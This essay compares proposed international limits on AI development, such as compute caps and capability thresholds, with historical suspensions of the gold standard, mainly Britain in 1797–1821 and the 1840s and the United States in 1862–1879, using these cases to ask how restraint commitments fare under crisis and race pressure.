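# Would international AI restraint commitments survive a crisis? A comparison with suspensions of the gold standard

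## The gold standard as a promise with an exception

Under the gold standard, a government defined its currency as a fixed weight of gold and promised to exchange one for the other on demand. Economists call that promise convertibility, and the fixed gold value of a currency its parity. Britain kept the promise without a break from 1821 to 1914. Germany, France and the Scandinavian countries adopted the gold standard in the 1870s and the United States in 1879, and by 1914 its members included countries as far apart as Japan and Argentina. The First World War ended this "classical" gold standard, and a revival in the 1920s broke down in the 1930s.

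Governments sometimes suspended convertibility in an emergency, meaning that they stopped paying out gold but intended to resume. Some returned to the old parity, occasionally after many years, while others returned at a lower one or never did. Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, argued that a temporary wartime suspension, followed by a return to the old parity, was part of the promise. AI companies and rival states now make or propose promises of restraint, such as limits on the computing power used to train AI systems. These will be hardest to keep in a crisis, when a rival seems about to pull ahead. The history of the gold standard shows what happened to a costly promise in many past crises.

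### How convertibility worked

The parity between the pound and the dollar was the ratio of their gold contents. From 1837 to 1933, apart from the suspension during and after the Civil War, the American price of gold was $20.67 an ounce, so a dollar was worth about 23.22 grains of pure gold. The British Mint price was £3 17s 10½d for an ounce of coinage gold, which was eleven-twelfths pure, so a pound was worth about 113 grains of pure gold. *Money*, a British account from after the First World War, gives the same figure. This makes a pound worth about $4.87. The economist Lawrence Officer gives the exact rate as $4.8665635.

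Anyone with a Bank of England note could exchange it for gold coin, and anyone with bullion could have the Mint turn it into coin, though in practice sellers took their gold to the Bank to avoid the Mint's delays. People were free to melt coin down or ship it abroad. Shippers had to cover freight, insurance, packing and the interest forgone during the voyage. Officer's estimates for 1911–1914 put the total at about 0.50 percent of the value of gold sent from the United States to Britain and 0.59 percent for gold sent the other way. The exchange rate could therefore move between roughly $4.84 and $4.89 per pound before shipping gold became profitable. If the pound rose past $4.89 in New York, a dealer could buy gold from the US Treasury, ship it to London, sell it to the Bank of England for pounds, and sell the pounds in New York at a profit. These sales pushed the pound back down. Officer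 points out that dealers did this only because they trusted both governments to keep dealing at the fixed price, at least for the length of the voyage.

A central bank's gold reserve covered only part of the claims on it. In a group of eleven major countries, gold coin made up about a tenth of all money by 1913, and the rest was mostly paper notes and bank deposits. Many countries legally required a minimum gold reserve ratio of between a third and a half, according to Kydland and Wynne (2002), in *Alternative Monetary Constitutions and the Quest for Price Stability*. They write the relationship between gold and money as M = qQ/λ, where M is the money the central bank has issued, q the fixed price of gold, Q its stock of gold, and λ the fraction of the money that gold backs. If λ is 0.4, a loss of £1 million in gold obliges the bank to withdraw £2.5 million of its notes, unless it lets the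 ratio fall.

The Bank of England tried to act before matters went that far. When its gold fell relative to its notes, it usually raised Bank Rate, the interest rate at which it lent. Other London rates rose too, and money came in from abroad to earn them, which raised the pound above the exchange rate at which gold left the country. The Cunliffe Committee (1918), which advised the British government on the currency as the war ended, also described a slower effect, in which more expensive loans discouraged business spending, and this lowered prices, held back imports and helped exports. Officer counts almost 200 changes in Bank Rate between 1880 and 1913. The Bank needed to adjust its rate more than its neighbours did, since it held only about 3 percent of the world's official gold in 1913. The Bank of France, with a far larger reserve, kept its rate stable and let gold come and go. How much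 of the system's stability these adjustments explain is in dispute, since the flows of gold were small. Either way, British firms paid more for credit when the Bank raised its rate to protect convertibility, even if trade was already slack.

### Time inconsistency

A government gains from promising convertibility because people who trust its money will hold that money and lend to the government at low interest rates. Once they have lent, the government has a reason to print notes and repay them in money that buys less. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that a promise may be worth making today even though its maker will prefer to break it later. Kydland and Prescott (1977) set out its general form in *Rules Rather than Discretion*.

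Their clearest example is a flood plain. A government doesn't want anyone to build houses there, so it announces that it will put up no dams or levees. But people can see that once the houses stand, any reasonable government will protect them. So they build, and the army's engineers then build the levees. The government acts sensibly at each step and ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public does best if everyone may copy it, but if the government always allowed copying, people would soon invent less.

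Kydland and Prescott also put the point in algebra. Take two periods. The public makes a choice x₁ in the first period and x₂ in the second, and the government sets a policy π₂ in the second. Because people look ahead, x₁ depends on the π₂ they expect. If S measures social welfare, a government planning in advance picks π₂ so that

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂x₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁] = 0

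The long final term measures how much expecting the policy affected welfare by changing the public's earlier choice. By the second period the government can no longer alter that choice, x₁, so the term drops out and a different π₂ looks best. The original plan still looks best only if the term was zero all along, either because expectations did not affect the earlier choice or because changing that choice did not affect welfare.

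Kydland and Prescott remark that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" for discretion to go wrong. The Nobel Prize's *Business Cycles and Time-consistent Economic Policy* (2004), a public guide to their prize-winning work, likewise stresses that the policymaker may want exactly what the citizens want. Kydland and Wynne call a plan time consistent if a government that solves the problem again one period later, with no new information, arrives at the same plan. The condition about new information matters a good deal for gold, because a government that changes course when a war breaks out is responding to new information, while one that changes course because bondholders have already handed over their money is not.

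Bordo and Kydland applied the idea to public debt. They cite a model of Prescott's in which a government that cannot bind itself always defaults on its debt to avoid raising taxes that distort the economy. Lenders foresee this, so the debt is worth nothing, and the government has to balance its budget in every period, presumably including wartime. On this view, convertibility mainly served to let governments borrow.

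Some economists doubt that governments need binding rules. Kydland and Wynne quote Alan Blinder, who held that central banks brought inflation down after 1980 by using their discretion with determination. When Blinder surveyed central bankers, most thought that credibility (the degree to which others expect a promise to hold when it becomes hard to keep) comes from a good track record. That counts against the view that only a formal rule can bind a government. It does less to weaken the case for gold, because a track record was a large part of what bound governments under the gold standard.

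### The contingent rule

*Rules vs. Discretion*, from the St. Louis Fed, explains that policymakers can respond differently to different events and still be following a rule, provided they choose the responses in advance. Bordo and Kydland call the gold standard a contingent rule, meaning a rule with an escape clause. In their notation, z is 1 when a country is on gold and 0 when it is off. If war i begins at date hᵢ and ends at date eᵢ, the rule is z = 0 from hᵢ until eᵢ + d, and z = 1 at all other times. The delay d is the same after every war and gives the government time to get its finances back in order.

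The escape clause had three conditions. The trigger, the event that justified using it, had to be what *The Specie Standard as a Contingent Rule* (Bordo and Schwartz 1994) calls a "well understood, exogenously produced emergency", meaning one that came from outside the monetary system. ("Specie" means gold or silver coin.) War qualified because governments hardly ever start wars as a pretext for printing money. The suspension also had to be temporary, lasting for the war and some period of adjustment. Finally, the government had to resume at the old parity, even though prices had usually risen in the meantime and had to be forced back down.

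Resumption at the old parity made the exception useful. During a suspension the government could pay its bills in paper notes and sell bonds priced in those notes. Someone who lent 100 paper pounds when they would buy only 80 pounds' worth of gold could expect 100 pounds at their full gold value once the suspension ended, and so would accept a lower rate of interest. However, people who saw a war coming would pay less for government bonds than they would have under an unconditional promise. Bordo and Kydland presume that easier wartime finance outweighed this disadvantage.

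Bordo and Schwartz name two breaches: putting off the return to gold beyond a reasonable delay after the war, and returning at a devalued parity. Either would make the public warier of lending in the next war, even if the government claimed to be following the same rule as before. They don't say how long a reasonable delay is, and the historical record doesn't settle the question. Britain resumed six years after the end of the Napoleonic Wars and the United States almost fourteen years after its Civil War, and both count as having kept the rule. The thesis is weak here, because if any delay that ends in a return was reasonable, historians can recognise the rule only after the event, whereas lenders had to judge it at the time. Bordo and Kydland concede that it is hard to tell a permitted suspension from a change of regime. They suggest looking at official statements, parliamentary debates,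 how often a country suspended, and what people's financial decisions imply about their expectations.

On the usual account, governments kept the bargain mostly to protect their reputations. *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, by Grossman and Van Huyck, models lenders who distinguish excusable default, in circumstances that everyone can see are bad, from unjustified repudiation. When the long-run loss of trust outweighs the short-run gain from repudiating, rulers sometimes default excusably but never repudiate. Reputation restrains rulers less when they put little weight on the future, so lenders limit how much they will lend them. Some countries added legal obstacles. In Sweden before 1914, changing the gold laws took two identical votes in parliament with an election in between. Countries that wanted to borrow in London had a further motive, since they believed lenders there took convertibility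 as a sign of sound finances.

Not every country behaved this way. Bordo and Schwartz surveyed 21 countries and divided them into a core of four (Britain, France, Germany and, after some argument, the United States) and a periphery of seventeen, many of them borrowers from the core. They judge the core's record between 1880 and 1914 unblemished. France had already used the clause twice, in 1848–1850 after a revolution and in 1870–1878 during and after its war with Prussia. The Bank of France limited its note issue both times, and the franc stayed close to parity. In the periphery, Australia and Canada were as faithful as the core before 1914, but Italy left gold in 1866 to pay for a war against Austria, stayed off until 1883 largely because of budget deficits, and left again in 1894. *The Gold Standard as a Rule* (Bordo and Kydland 1990), an earlier version of the 1992 paper, concludes that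 countries outside the leading group often treated the rule "more as a desirable goal than an operational constraint".

Italian bond prices give some idea of how much lenders valued the promise. Between 1866 and 1883, with convertibility suspended, the risk premium on Italian government bonds over French ones averaged more than 2 percent a year. While Italy was on gold, from 1884 to 1894, the premium was close to zero. It rose again after the second suspension, but fell to about 0.5 percent after 1902, although Italy was still formally off gold. By then the government was running frequent surpluses and the lira had returned nearly to parity. Lenders seem to have given more weight to Italy's conduct than to its legal status. However, the effects of gold and sound budgets cannot be separated in these figures, because the two tended to coincide.

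### Why the exception had to be simple

Bordo and Kydland concede that in theory the best rule would list every circumstance that justifies a departure, but they argue for including only the most important one, because each further exception makes it harder for the public to tell whether the government means to keep its word. Kydland and Prescott had already recommended rules simple enough "so it is obvious when a policymaker deviates", with procedures that make them slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that any new rule from Congress take effect only after two years. The gold standard was easy to monitor in normal times, and Kydland and Wynne stress how little skill it took to see whether a central bank was buying and selling gold at the announced price. They add that the escape clause may have made the rule somewhat less transparent, but that a common understanding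 of when the clause applied limited the problem.

Bordo and Schwartz are stricter, and call it crucial that the rule be transparent and allow only a few contingencies. They are concerned about moral hazard, the temptation to take risks or liberties when somebody else bears the consequences, and about incomplete information, since a government knows more than the public about why it is suspending. If the list of acceptable reasons is long, the government can generally find one that fits.

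War made a good trigger because people could verify it without relying on the government. Bordo and Schwartz think that a temporary suspension in a banking panic may also have been permissible, provided the monetary authorities had not caused the panic. That condition was hard to check, because a drain of gold caused by a failure abroad could look much the same from outside, for months, as one caused by a central bank that had issued too many notes. The same doubt applied to a collapse in the price of a country's exports. Suspending for either reason was therefore more likely than suspending for war to look like an excuse. This was hard on countries that lived by selling coffee, nitrate or wool, because their emergencies were often export price collapses. The rule's simplicity made it credible, but also made it suit the core better than the periphery.

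The Bretton Woods system, which governed exchange rates from 1945 to 1971, shows the problems a vague trigger can cause. Member countries fixed their currencies to the dollar and could change the rate in a "fundamental disequilibrium", a term nobody ever defined. Changes to the rate brought speculative attacks, which grew more serious as capital controls became less effective. The clause also did not require a country to return to its original rate.

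### Limits on AI and the pressure to drop them

A compute cap limits the computing power a developer may use to train an AI system, measured in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act contains a figure of this type, 10²⁵ operations, but crossing it brings extra requirements rather than a prohibition, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). Such a number is appealing because it is as definite as a weight of gold, and a training run either exceeds it or does not. However, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, developers now make models more capable with methods the usual count can miss, such as distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a restraint or safeguard is meant to apply. Some developers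 name such levels in advance, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical knowledge make biological or chemical weapons. A capability threshold is more closely tied to the danger than a compute cap, but it is harder to measure. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that an AI agent's measured ability changes with the computing power testers let it spend on a task, so two honest testers could disagree about whether a model has crossed the line.

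Race pressure is the incentive to drop a restraint because a rival may gain a lasting lead. It grows as AI progress speeds up, because a pause of the same length then gives up more progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on its index of AI ability has risen 90 percent faster since April 2024. At that pace, a six-month pause gives up about as much progress as an eleven-month pause did before. A developer or state will therefore want to know whether its rivals have stopped too, which makes verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping an agreement, very important.

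### Five questions

If Bordo, Kydland and Schwartz are right about gold, a suspension does not by itself show that a promise has failed. Whether the promise survives depends on the answers to five questions, which apply both to a central bank in 1797 and to an AI developer today.

1. What was the trigger? An outside emergency that people recognised beforehand counts for more than a reason that somebody found at the time.
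2. Who could check it? Lenders could see a war for themselves, but had to guess at the causes of a bank run.
3. What did suspending cost? If it cost nothing, parties would do it often. If it cost too much, they might never make the promise.
4. What bound the party to return? It might be reputation, law, or the need to borrow again.
5. Did it return on the old terms?

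## Wartime suspensions that ended in a return: Britain 1797–1821 and the United States 1862–1879

Britain stayed off gold for 24 years and the United States for 17, and each came back at the old parity. These were the longest suspensions in the core countries before 1914, and the case for seeing the gold standard as a rule with an escape clause depends heavily on them. Both suspensions lasted years beyond the wars that caused them, and many people in each country opposed the return. Lenders at the time may therefore not have expected it, even if it looks inevitable now.

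### Britain stops paying in gold

Britain went to war with revolutionary France in 1793. The Bank of England, then a private company, held about £7 million of gold in early 1794 but only £3.3 million by late 1795, according to *‘Midas, transmuting all, into paper’* (Chadha and Newby, 2013). The prime minister, William Pitt, was borrowing from the Bank to support Britain's allies on the Continent. Gold was also flowing back to France, where the paper currency, the assignat, had collapsed and people needed coin.

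In 1796 people in Britain who feared an invasion began to hoard gold guineas. On 18 February 1797 farmers around Newcastle, who had sold their cattle cheaply, went almost all together to the local banks to cash their notes. Two days later the Newcastle banks jointly stopped paying gold, and banks in Sunderland and Durham followed. On 22 February a small French force landed at Fishguard in Wales, and the news reached London on Saturday the 25th. By then the Bank of England had lost nearly £1 million in gold in a week. It had £1.3 million left against about £10 million of notes (Antipa and Chamley 2017, *Monetary and Fiscal Policy in England during the French Wars (1793-1821)*).

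At a Sunday meeting with George III, the Privy Council, his formal body of advisers, ordered the Bank to stop paying out gold until Parliament could consider the matter. The next day, London's merchants and bankers resolved to accept Bank notes in payment of any sum, and hundreds of firms signed the declaration in *The Times*. They were protecting themselves as well as the Bank, because London firms paid one another in notes rather than coin. The quantity of notes had fallen by nearly a fifth in about a month, and many of these firms could have failed if the remaining notes had lost their face value. The Bank's gold recovered from under £1 million in March to over £4 million in August.

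Antipa and Chamley describe February's events as an ordinary bank run that the suspension stopped. The Bank soon wanted to resume, but Pitt refused because convertibility had made the war harder to finance and another run would have forced another suspension. O'Brien and Palma (2020), in *Danger to the Old Lady of Threadneedle Street?*, accept that war finance, the French demand for gold, distrust of country banks and the run itself help to explain the timing. So a panic started the suspension, but the war, a trigger everyone could see, prolonged it.

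### The extensions, 1797–1819

In May 1797 Parliament passed an Act that barred the Bank from paying out gold, with small exceptions, and protected it from lawsuits by holders of its notes. The Act was to run only until 24 June, but Parliament renewed it repeatedly, each time until a stated date or until some time after a peace treaty. Six prime ministers and thirteen governors of the Bank held office before the suspension ended. Chadha and Newby found that none of the Acts mentioned returning at a price other than the original one, and they suggest that the expiry dates were meant to constrain later ministers. However, each expiry date also gave Parliament a convenient occasion to postpone the return again.

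Parliament avoided declaring the notes legal tender, partly because the phrase would have reminded people of the assignats and partly to maintain the view that the measure was temporary. It gave way in 1811, after a landowner, Lord King, announced that he would accept notes for rent only at their value in gold.

The first ten years were fairly calm. During the peace of 1802–1803 the Bank was ready to resume gold payments several times, but the government asked it to wait, and then war returned. Pitt's income tax, Britain's first, reduced the need to borrow from 1799, and the Bank lent mainly to merchants. But its note issue rose from £17 million in 1808 to £27 million in 1816. By 1810 the market price of gold had reached £4 12s an ounce, against the Mint's £3 17s 10½d, and the pound had fallen 16 to 20 percent below par against the main European currencies.

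The House of Commons appointed a committee to find out why the price of gold was so high. After holding 31 meetings and hearing 29 witnesses, the committee published the Bullion Report in June 1810. It concluded that the Bank had issued too many notes, and recommended a return to gold at the old parity within two years. The economist David Ricardo, the Bank's best-known critic, also blamed the notes. The Bank's defenders replied that it issued notes only against sound commercial bills, which were short-term debts backed by goods on their way to market, and that the notes came back once merchants sold the goods and repaid their loans. They blamed the high price of gold on bad harvests, trade blockades and payments to allies abroad. A real weakness in the Bank's case was that it was lending at 5 percent, the legal maximum, and when prices were rising quickly merchants had good reason to borrow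 more at that rate, however sound their bills.

Historians still disagree about this. Antipa and Chamley side partly with the Bank, because prices rose much less than the quantity of notes up to 1810 and rose permanently only when war spending worsened the government's finances. The two-year timetable was probably unrealistic, given how little gold the Bank held. The government opposed resuming in wartime, and Parliament did not adopt the timetable. But Chadha and Newby think the inquiry helped hold the Bank to its original promise, because it publicly measured the Bank's conduct against the old price of gold.

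The strain was greatest in the last years of the war. Between 1812 and 1815 the Bank held on average £16.5 million of Exchequer bills (short-term government debt) that it had bought directly, compared with £4 million in the war years before 1810. In mid-1813 the premium on gold (the excess of its market price over the Mint price) reached 45 percent, according to *How Fiscal Policy Affects the Price Level* (Antipa 2014). At that premium, £100 in notes bought gold worth only £69 at the Mint price.

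The suspension continued after Napoleon's defeat at Waterloo in June 1815 removed the reason for it. Parliament had planned to resume gold payments six months after the war, but the government postponed the return to July 1816, then to July 1818, and then again. Each time the Bank said that the exchange rate was unfavourable. The Bank's holdings of government debt rose by 40 percent between early 1816 and August 1818, and its directors insisted that they could not resume until the government repaid much of what it owed the Bank. Bordo and Kydland count these postponements against Britain because they think each one made the public doubt the government's intentions a little more.

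Parliament settled the terms in 1819, in a law usually called Peel's Act after Robert Peel, who had led the inquiry behind it. The Bank would start giving gold for notes in February 1820, at a price that could move only towards the old parity, and would pay in full by May 1823. The government was to repay £10 million, more than half of its short-term debt to the Bank, and the Bank could no longer lend to it for more than three months without Parliament's approval. These clauses dealt with the cause of the earlier delays, which was that the Bank and the government could each blame the other. The Bank rebuilt its gold reserves, partly by buying at a loss, and resumed full payment on 1 May 1821, two years early.

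### What the British return cost

Britain had to bring prices back down before it could resume. According to Antipa and Chamley, prices peaked in 1813 at about 40 percent above their level before the suspension, then fell by a little under 30 percent to near the old level by 1821. On the different index that Antipa used, prices were still 21 percent higher in 1819 than in 1797. The two series don't fit together exactly, but a large part of the fall seems to have come in the two years after Parliament set the date for resumption.

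Unemployment rose from 5 to 17 percent in the depression of 1816. Antipa and Chamley list this among the costs of reversing the wartime expansion, but the return to gold did not cause all of it. Military spending fell from 20 to 5 percent of national income after Waterloo, and the army and navy discharged large numbers of men. Britain would have had a few hard years even if it had kept its paper currency. The later deflation is easier to blame on the return to gold, and it had a longer-lasting effect on the public debt, which stood at 226 percent of national income in 1815 and 260 percent in 1819. Every fall in prices made that debt a heavier burden on taxpayers and more valuable to bondholders.

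The people who gained from the return also had the votes. Registered voters made up about 1.5 percent of the population, and many of them, like many members of Parliament, owned government bonds. Manchester, with 200,000 people, had no member of Parliament. Trade unions were illegal, and in 1817 the government suspended protection against imprisonment without trial. In August 1819, a month after Peel's Act became law, soldiers broke up a meeting in Manchester calling for universal suffrage, and 15 people died. Farmers and Birmingham manufacturers opposed the return in Parliament and asked for a cheaper pound instead, but they could not stop it.

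### Greenbacks and the Resumption Act

When the Civil War began in 1861, the American government planned to pay for it with taxes and loans. Within a year it was also printing notes, known as greenbacks. The Legal Tender Acts, the first of which Congress passed in February 1862, obliged people to accept the notes for most debts. The presumption was that the government would one day redeem them in gold, but the Acts set no date or method, so the promise was looser than the British one. In July 1864, when greenbacks were at their lowest value, $100 in gold cost about $285 in greenbacks.

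A year after the war, Congress began the return to gold with the Contraction Act of April 1866, which allowed the Treasury to withdraw greenbacks gradually so that the rest would rise in value. Prices fell, the public protested, and Congress repealed the Act in February 1868. For the next seven years, "hard-money" politicians, who wanted a quick return at the old parity, fought "soft-money" politicians. Some soft-money politicians opposed gold altogether, others wanted a lower parity, and others only wanted to wait until the economy had grown enough to need all the notes, so that prices would not be forced down.

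Policy shifted back and forth between the two sides. In 1869 Congress promised to repay the government's bonds in gold. In February 1870 the Supreme Court ruled the Legal Tender Acts unconstitutional, but it reversed itself in May 1871. In 1873 the Treasury put $26 million of retired greenbacks back into circulation. After losing the House of Representatives, the Republicans passed the Resumption Act by a majority of one in January 1875, before the new members took their seats. The act required the Treasury to begin paying gold for greenbacks on 1 January 1879.

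The Treasury started to build up gold and retire notes, but the 1876 presidential election put the resumption date at risk. The Greenback Party's candidate, Peter Cooper, opposed resumption, Samuel Tilden was a soft-money Democrat, and Rutherford Hayes was a hard-money Republican. Hayes won by one electoral vote. Bordo and Kydland cite the historian Irwin Unger's judgement that Tilden would at most have changed the date. The Treasury resumed gold payments on the appointed day, at the old parity.

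American wholesale prices roughly halved between the end of the war and 1879, a much larger fall than in Britain. A farmer who borrowed $1,000 in 1865 had to sell about twice as much produce to repay it in 1879 as he would have in 1865, before any interest. The economy was in a slump from 1873 to 1879, but output over the whole period grew fast. Much of the fall in prices came from this growth, because the quantity of goods sold rose while the quantity of money grew slowly. The government therefore did not have to destroy most of the greenbacks to bring prices down. The growth also makes it hard to say how much of the slump resulted from the return to gold.

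### How historians test whether people expected the return

If British lenders had expected the government to cheat them, they would have demanded very high interest, and the evidence suggests that they mostly did not. The standard government bond, the consol, paid £3 a year for ever, so a buyer who paid £50 for one earned 6 percent. Its price rose from 50½ to 52½ when the Council announced the suspension. The yield peaked at around 6 percent in May 1798, returned to its pre-suspension level by 1799, and stayed below its 1790s peaks for the rest of the war. Buyers also hoped for a capital gain once peace came. The Cato Institute calculates that consols rose by 33 points in the ten years after their low in the American War of Independence. Investors could reasonably expect a similar rise, but only if the pounds they received were worth something.

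Low yields do not prove that lenders expected a return to the old parity, however. The income tax and the budget surpluses it produced (before interest on the debt) would have reassured lenders under any monetary system. The World Economic Forum's *Unconventional monetary policy* (2016) makes the same point about 1797, arguing that the promise to repay the Bank was credible because the state could tax. A lender could also expect interest to be paid on time without expecting the pound to recover its full gold value.

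The premium on gold is a more direct measure, because it would vanish on the day of the return. Someone who exchanged gold for notes in mid-1813, at the 45 percent premium, and held them until May 1821 gained nearly 5 percent a year, on top of any interest from lending the notes out. If everyone had been certain of the return, people would have rushed to buy notes and the premium would have shrunk. The size of the gain suggests that many people in 1813 thought the return might come very late or never. But the premium also reflected the wartime need for gold, since Britain had to pay its armies and allies abroad while Napoleon's blockade cut the exports that would normally have covered those payments.

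In *Fiscal Sustainability and the Value of Money*, Antipa (2013) used prices alone to find the dates when the average premium shifted abruptly, then checked newspapers to see what had just happened. There were ten such dates in daily prices from 1811 to 1823. The premium fell by 60 percent around the peace of 1814, doubled when Napoleon escaped from Elba and returned to Paris in March 1815, and fell again after Waterloo. It also fell in April 1816, although the government had just put off the return to gold by two years. Antipa argues that it fell because the Bank had begun to pay gold for some small notes, which people took as a sign of good faith. The premium rose in November 1817 amid riots, new government borrowing and demands for universal suffrage, and fell to zero in May 1819, when Parliament agreed the terms of Peel's Act.

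These results support the view that investors considered a return to gold likely but conditional, mainly on victory and sound public finances. However, the dates match events less closely than they seem to. Antipa connects the shift of 8 February 1811 with two battles that both took place after it, and they count as matches only because they fall within the statistical margin of error. In a long war, some news will fall near almost any date, so such matches may be coincidental.

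*British and French Finance During the Napoleonic Wars* (Bordo and White, 1990) uses reputation to explain why Britain left gold and had inflation while France, the weaker borrower, kept to its gold and silver standard throughout the wars. Britain had a long record of repaying its debts and Parliament debated its budgets in public, so people trusted it to borrow heavily and to suspend gold payments. France had ruined its credit before and during the Revolution, and had withdrawn the worthless assignats only in February 1797, the month Britain suspended. Nobody would have trusted another French paper currency, so Napoleon had to rely on taxes and money taken from conquered neighbours.

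Bordo and White, in work summarised by Bordo and Kydland, studied how the British government used its power to print money. Economic theory suggests that a government not bound by any promise would spread the burden of a war evenly over time, through both taxes and money creation. Britain spread its taxes this way but not its income from money creation, which supplied less than 5 percent of war revenue. Bordo and White infer that the promise to resume held the government back. This is plausible, but other factors could also explain it, since the Bank had shareholders and its own reasons for caution, and taxes paid for about 60 percent of the extra cost of the war. The comparison with France is also limited, because it includes only two countries, and the one with the better reputation also had the better tax system. It is better evidence for why people accepted the suspension in 1797 than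 for what they expected in 1813 or 1817.

For the United States, historians can measure expectations more directly, because the government had issued some bonds that paid in greenbacks and others that paid in gold. If investors expected greenbacks to gain 1 percent a year against gold, they would accept a greenback bond at 5 percent when a similar gold bond paid 6. In general,

greenback interest rate ≈ gold interest rate − expected annual rise of the greenback against gold

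Richard Roll and Charles Calomiris both found that greenback bonds paid less than gold bonds, so investors expected the notes to gain value. Calomiris also compared the expected rise with the actual one for each half-year from 1869 to 1878, and found differences close to zero except in two periods. In early 1869, when Congress promised to repay its bonds in gold, the greenback did better than expected by 1.53 on his measure. In the first half of 1876, with the election approaching, it did worse than expected by 1.46.

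This is the best evidence that people expected a return, and for the 1870s it is fairly strong. But the series begins after the hardest years, so it leaves out 1864, when the greenback was at its lowest, and 1868, when Congress repealed the Contraction Act. It also measures how well investors predicted the next six months, which they could do without knowing whether the greenback would ever reach its full gold value.

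### How much of the credibility is hindsight

Bordo and Kydland say that there was little discussion in Britain after 1810 of never resuming, or of resuming at a lower value. Antipa, however, thinks that a return to gold at a devalued pound was a real possibility, since it would have spared the country the deflation and lightened its debt. When the government extended the suspension in the spring of 1816, some of the Bank's shareholders talked about never paying in gold again. Thomas Attwood and the Birmingham currency reformers argued for permanent paper money, or at least for less gold in the pound. Antipa and Chamley conclude that the return was uncertain, and that later generations were wrong to think it had been easy. That mistake encouraged Britain to return to gold at the old value again in 1925.

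Luck played a part as well. Britain could not have returned at the old parity if it had lost the war, and for much of the period it was not winning. The American return depended on one vote in Congress and perhaps on one electoral vote. Bordo and Kydland accept that many features of the American case look like discretion rather than a rule. If either country had devalued, historians would probably now see the same debates and delays as early signs of it.

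However, the rival view can go too far, because people can expect a return without being certain of it. Prices show that investors judged the prospects carefully. They marked the pound down when the war went badly and up when it went well, and they did not panic at the postponement of 1816. If Unger is right about Tilden, the American election threatened the timing of the return more than the return itself. In Britain, the law also made devaluation harder, though it did not rule it out. Every Act kept the old price, so anyone who wanted to devalue would have had to propose it openly and win a vote.

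I think both governments' promises to return to gold were moderately credible when they suspended, and more credible once they had done something costly to keep them. Britain ran a surplus after the war and repaid debt to the Bank, and the United States decided to repay its bonds in gold. Britain's long record on gold before 1797 made its promise more credible at the start, but was not enough on its own to establish that credibility. Bordo and Schwartz suggest that a successful return may have made it easier to borrow in the next war, and Britain did finance a larger share of the First World War with debt and paper money than it had of the wars with France.

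### The silver scare of the 1890s

Americans continued to argue over money after resumption. Prices kept falling, and debtors who had once wanted more greenbacks now wanted more silver. Until 1873 anyone could have silver made into dollars, at a ratio of sixteen ounces of silver to one of gold. The Coinage Act of that year ended this right, and silver supporters called the act the "Crime of '73". By the mid-1890s the metal in a silver dollar was worth only about half a gold dollar, so unlimited silver coinage at the old ratio would have driven gold out of use and cut the dollar's value.

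Some supporters of silver did not want to break a promise, but argued that the country had been on a standard of both gold and silver before the war and that restoring it would have kept prices steadier. Others, including the Populist party, wanted inflation to help debtors at the expense of their creditors. Foreign holders of dollars would lose either way, so they had little reason to care which motive prevailed.

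Congress gave the silver side part of what it wanted. The Bland-Allison Act of 1878 required the Treasury to buy some silver, and the Sherman Silver Purchase Act of 1890 increased the amount. The Treasury paid for the silver with new notes, and in practice it gave gold to anyone who presented them. Claims on its gold therefore grew every month while the gold did not. In 1893 investors began to exchange their notes for gold, a banking panic followed, and Congress ended the Sherman Act's purchases before the end of the year. Many banks limited withdrawals, but the Treasury kept paying gold. It sold bonds four times between 1894 and 1896 to replenish its reserve.

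Vittorio Grilli estimated the chance of a successful run on the dollar's gold link in 1893 at not much more than 6 percent, which Bordo and Kydland cite as evidence that investors trusted the link. That is low for a year of panic, but the estimate comes from a model, and the Treasury's gold reserve fell further in early 1895. The political test came in 1896, when the Democrats nominated William Jennings Bryan, who campaigned for the free coinage of silver and lost to William McKinley. Prices then started to rise as new gold reached the market from South Africa and elsewhere, and the demand for silver coinage faded. In 1900 Congress made the gold dollar the legal standard.

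## Breaking the banknote limit to save the gold promise: Britain in 1847, 1857 and 1866

When Britain returned to gold in 1821, no law limited how many notes the Bank of England could issue, so long as it paid gold for them on demand. The Bank twice came close to failing. Bagehot's *Lombard Street* (1873) reports that its coin and bullion fell from £10.7 million to £1.3 million within a year in 1825, and that in the crisis of 1837–1839 its bullion fell to £2.4 million even though it drew £2 million from the Bank of France. Prime Minister Robert Peel responded with the Bank Charter Act of 1844, which limited the Bank's notes to protect its gold. Over the next 22 years ministers authorised the Bank to break this limit three times, although the Act gave them no power to do so, and the Bank paid gold for its notes throughout.

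### How the Bank could run out of notes

The Act divided the Bank into two departments with separate accounts. The Issue Department could issue £14 million of notes against securities, mostly government debt, and had to back every further note in full with gold or, for a small part, silver. The Banking Department took deposits and made loans as an ordinary bank would, and kept a reserve of notes to meet withdrawals. The Act also froze the note issues of the other English banks. Its supporters expected merchants to exchange notes for gold whenever the country imported too much, which would shrink the money supply and lower prices until the gold came back.

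The Bank's accounts for 23 October 1847, published in The London Gazette, the government's official newspaper, come to this in millions of pounds:

| Department | Owed | Held |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | Notes: 20.32 with the public, 1.55 with the Banking Department | Securities 14.00; gold and silver 7.87 |
| Banking | Deposits 13.35; shareholders' capital and other items 19.01 | Notes 1.55; coin 0.45; loans and securities 30.37 |

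If worried bankers had withdrawn £1 million of their deposits in notes, the Banking Department's notes would have fallen to £0.55 million, while the Issue Department's gold would have stayed where it was. A second withdrawal of the same size would have used up the Banking Department's remaining notes and all its coin, and left it about £5,000 short. It would then have had to stop paying its depositors, although the Bank still owned almost £8 million of gold and silver. This was a real danger in a domestic panic, because people mostly wanted notes. Bagehot explained that notes were legal tender, so anyone who held them could always pay his debts.

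Gold leaving the country drained the same reserve. Between the summer of 1846 and October 1847 the Bank's bullion fell by about £8 million, and the Banking Department's reserve fell by nearly as much. The public held roughly as many notes as before, so most of the automatic contraction had not happened. Huang and Thomas, in *The ghost of crises past, present and future*, blame the Banking Department for cutting its lending rate from 4 to 2.5 percent after 1844 to win business, and then being slow to raise it when gold began to leave.

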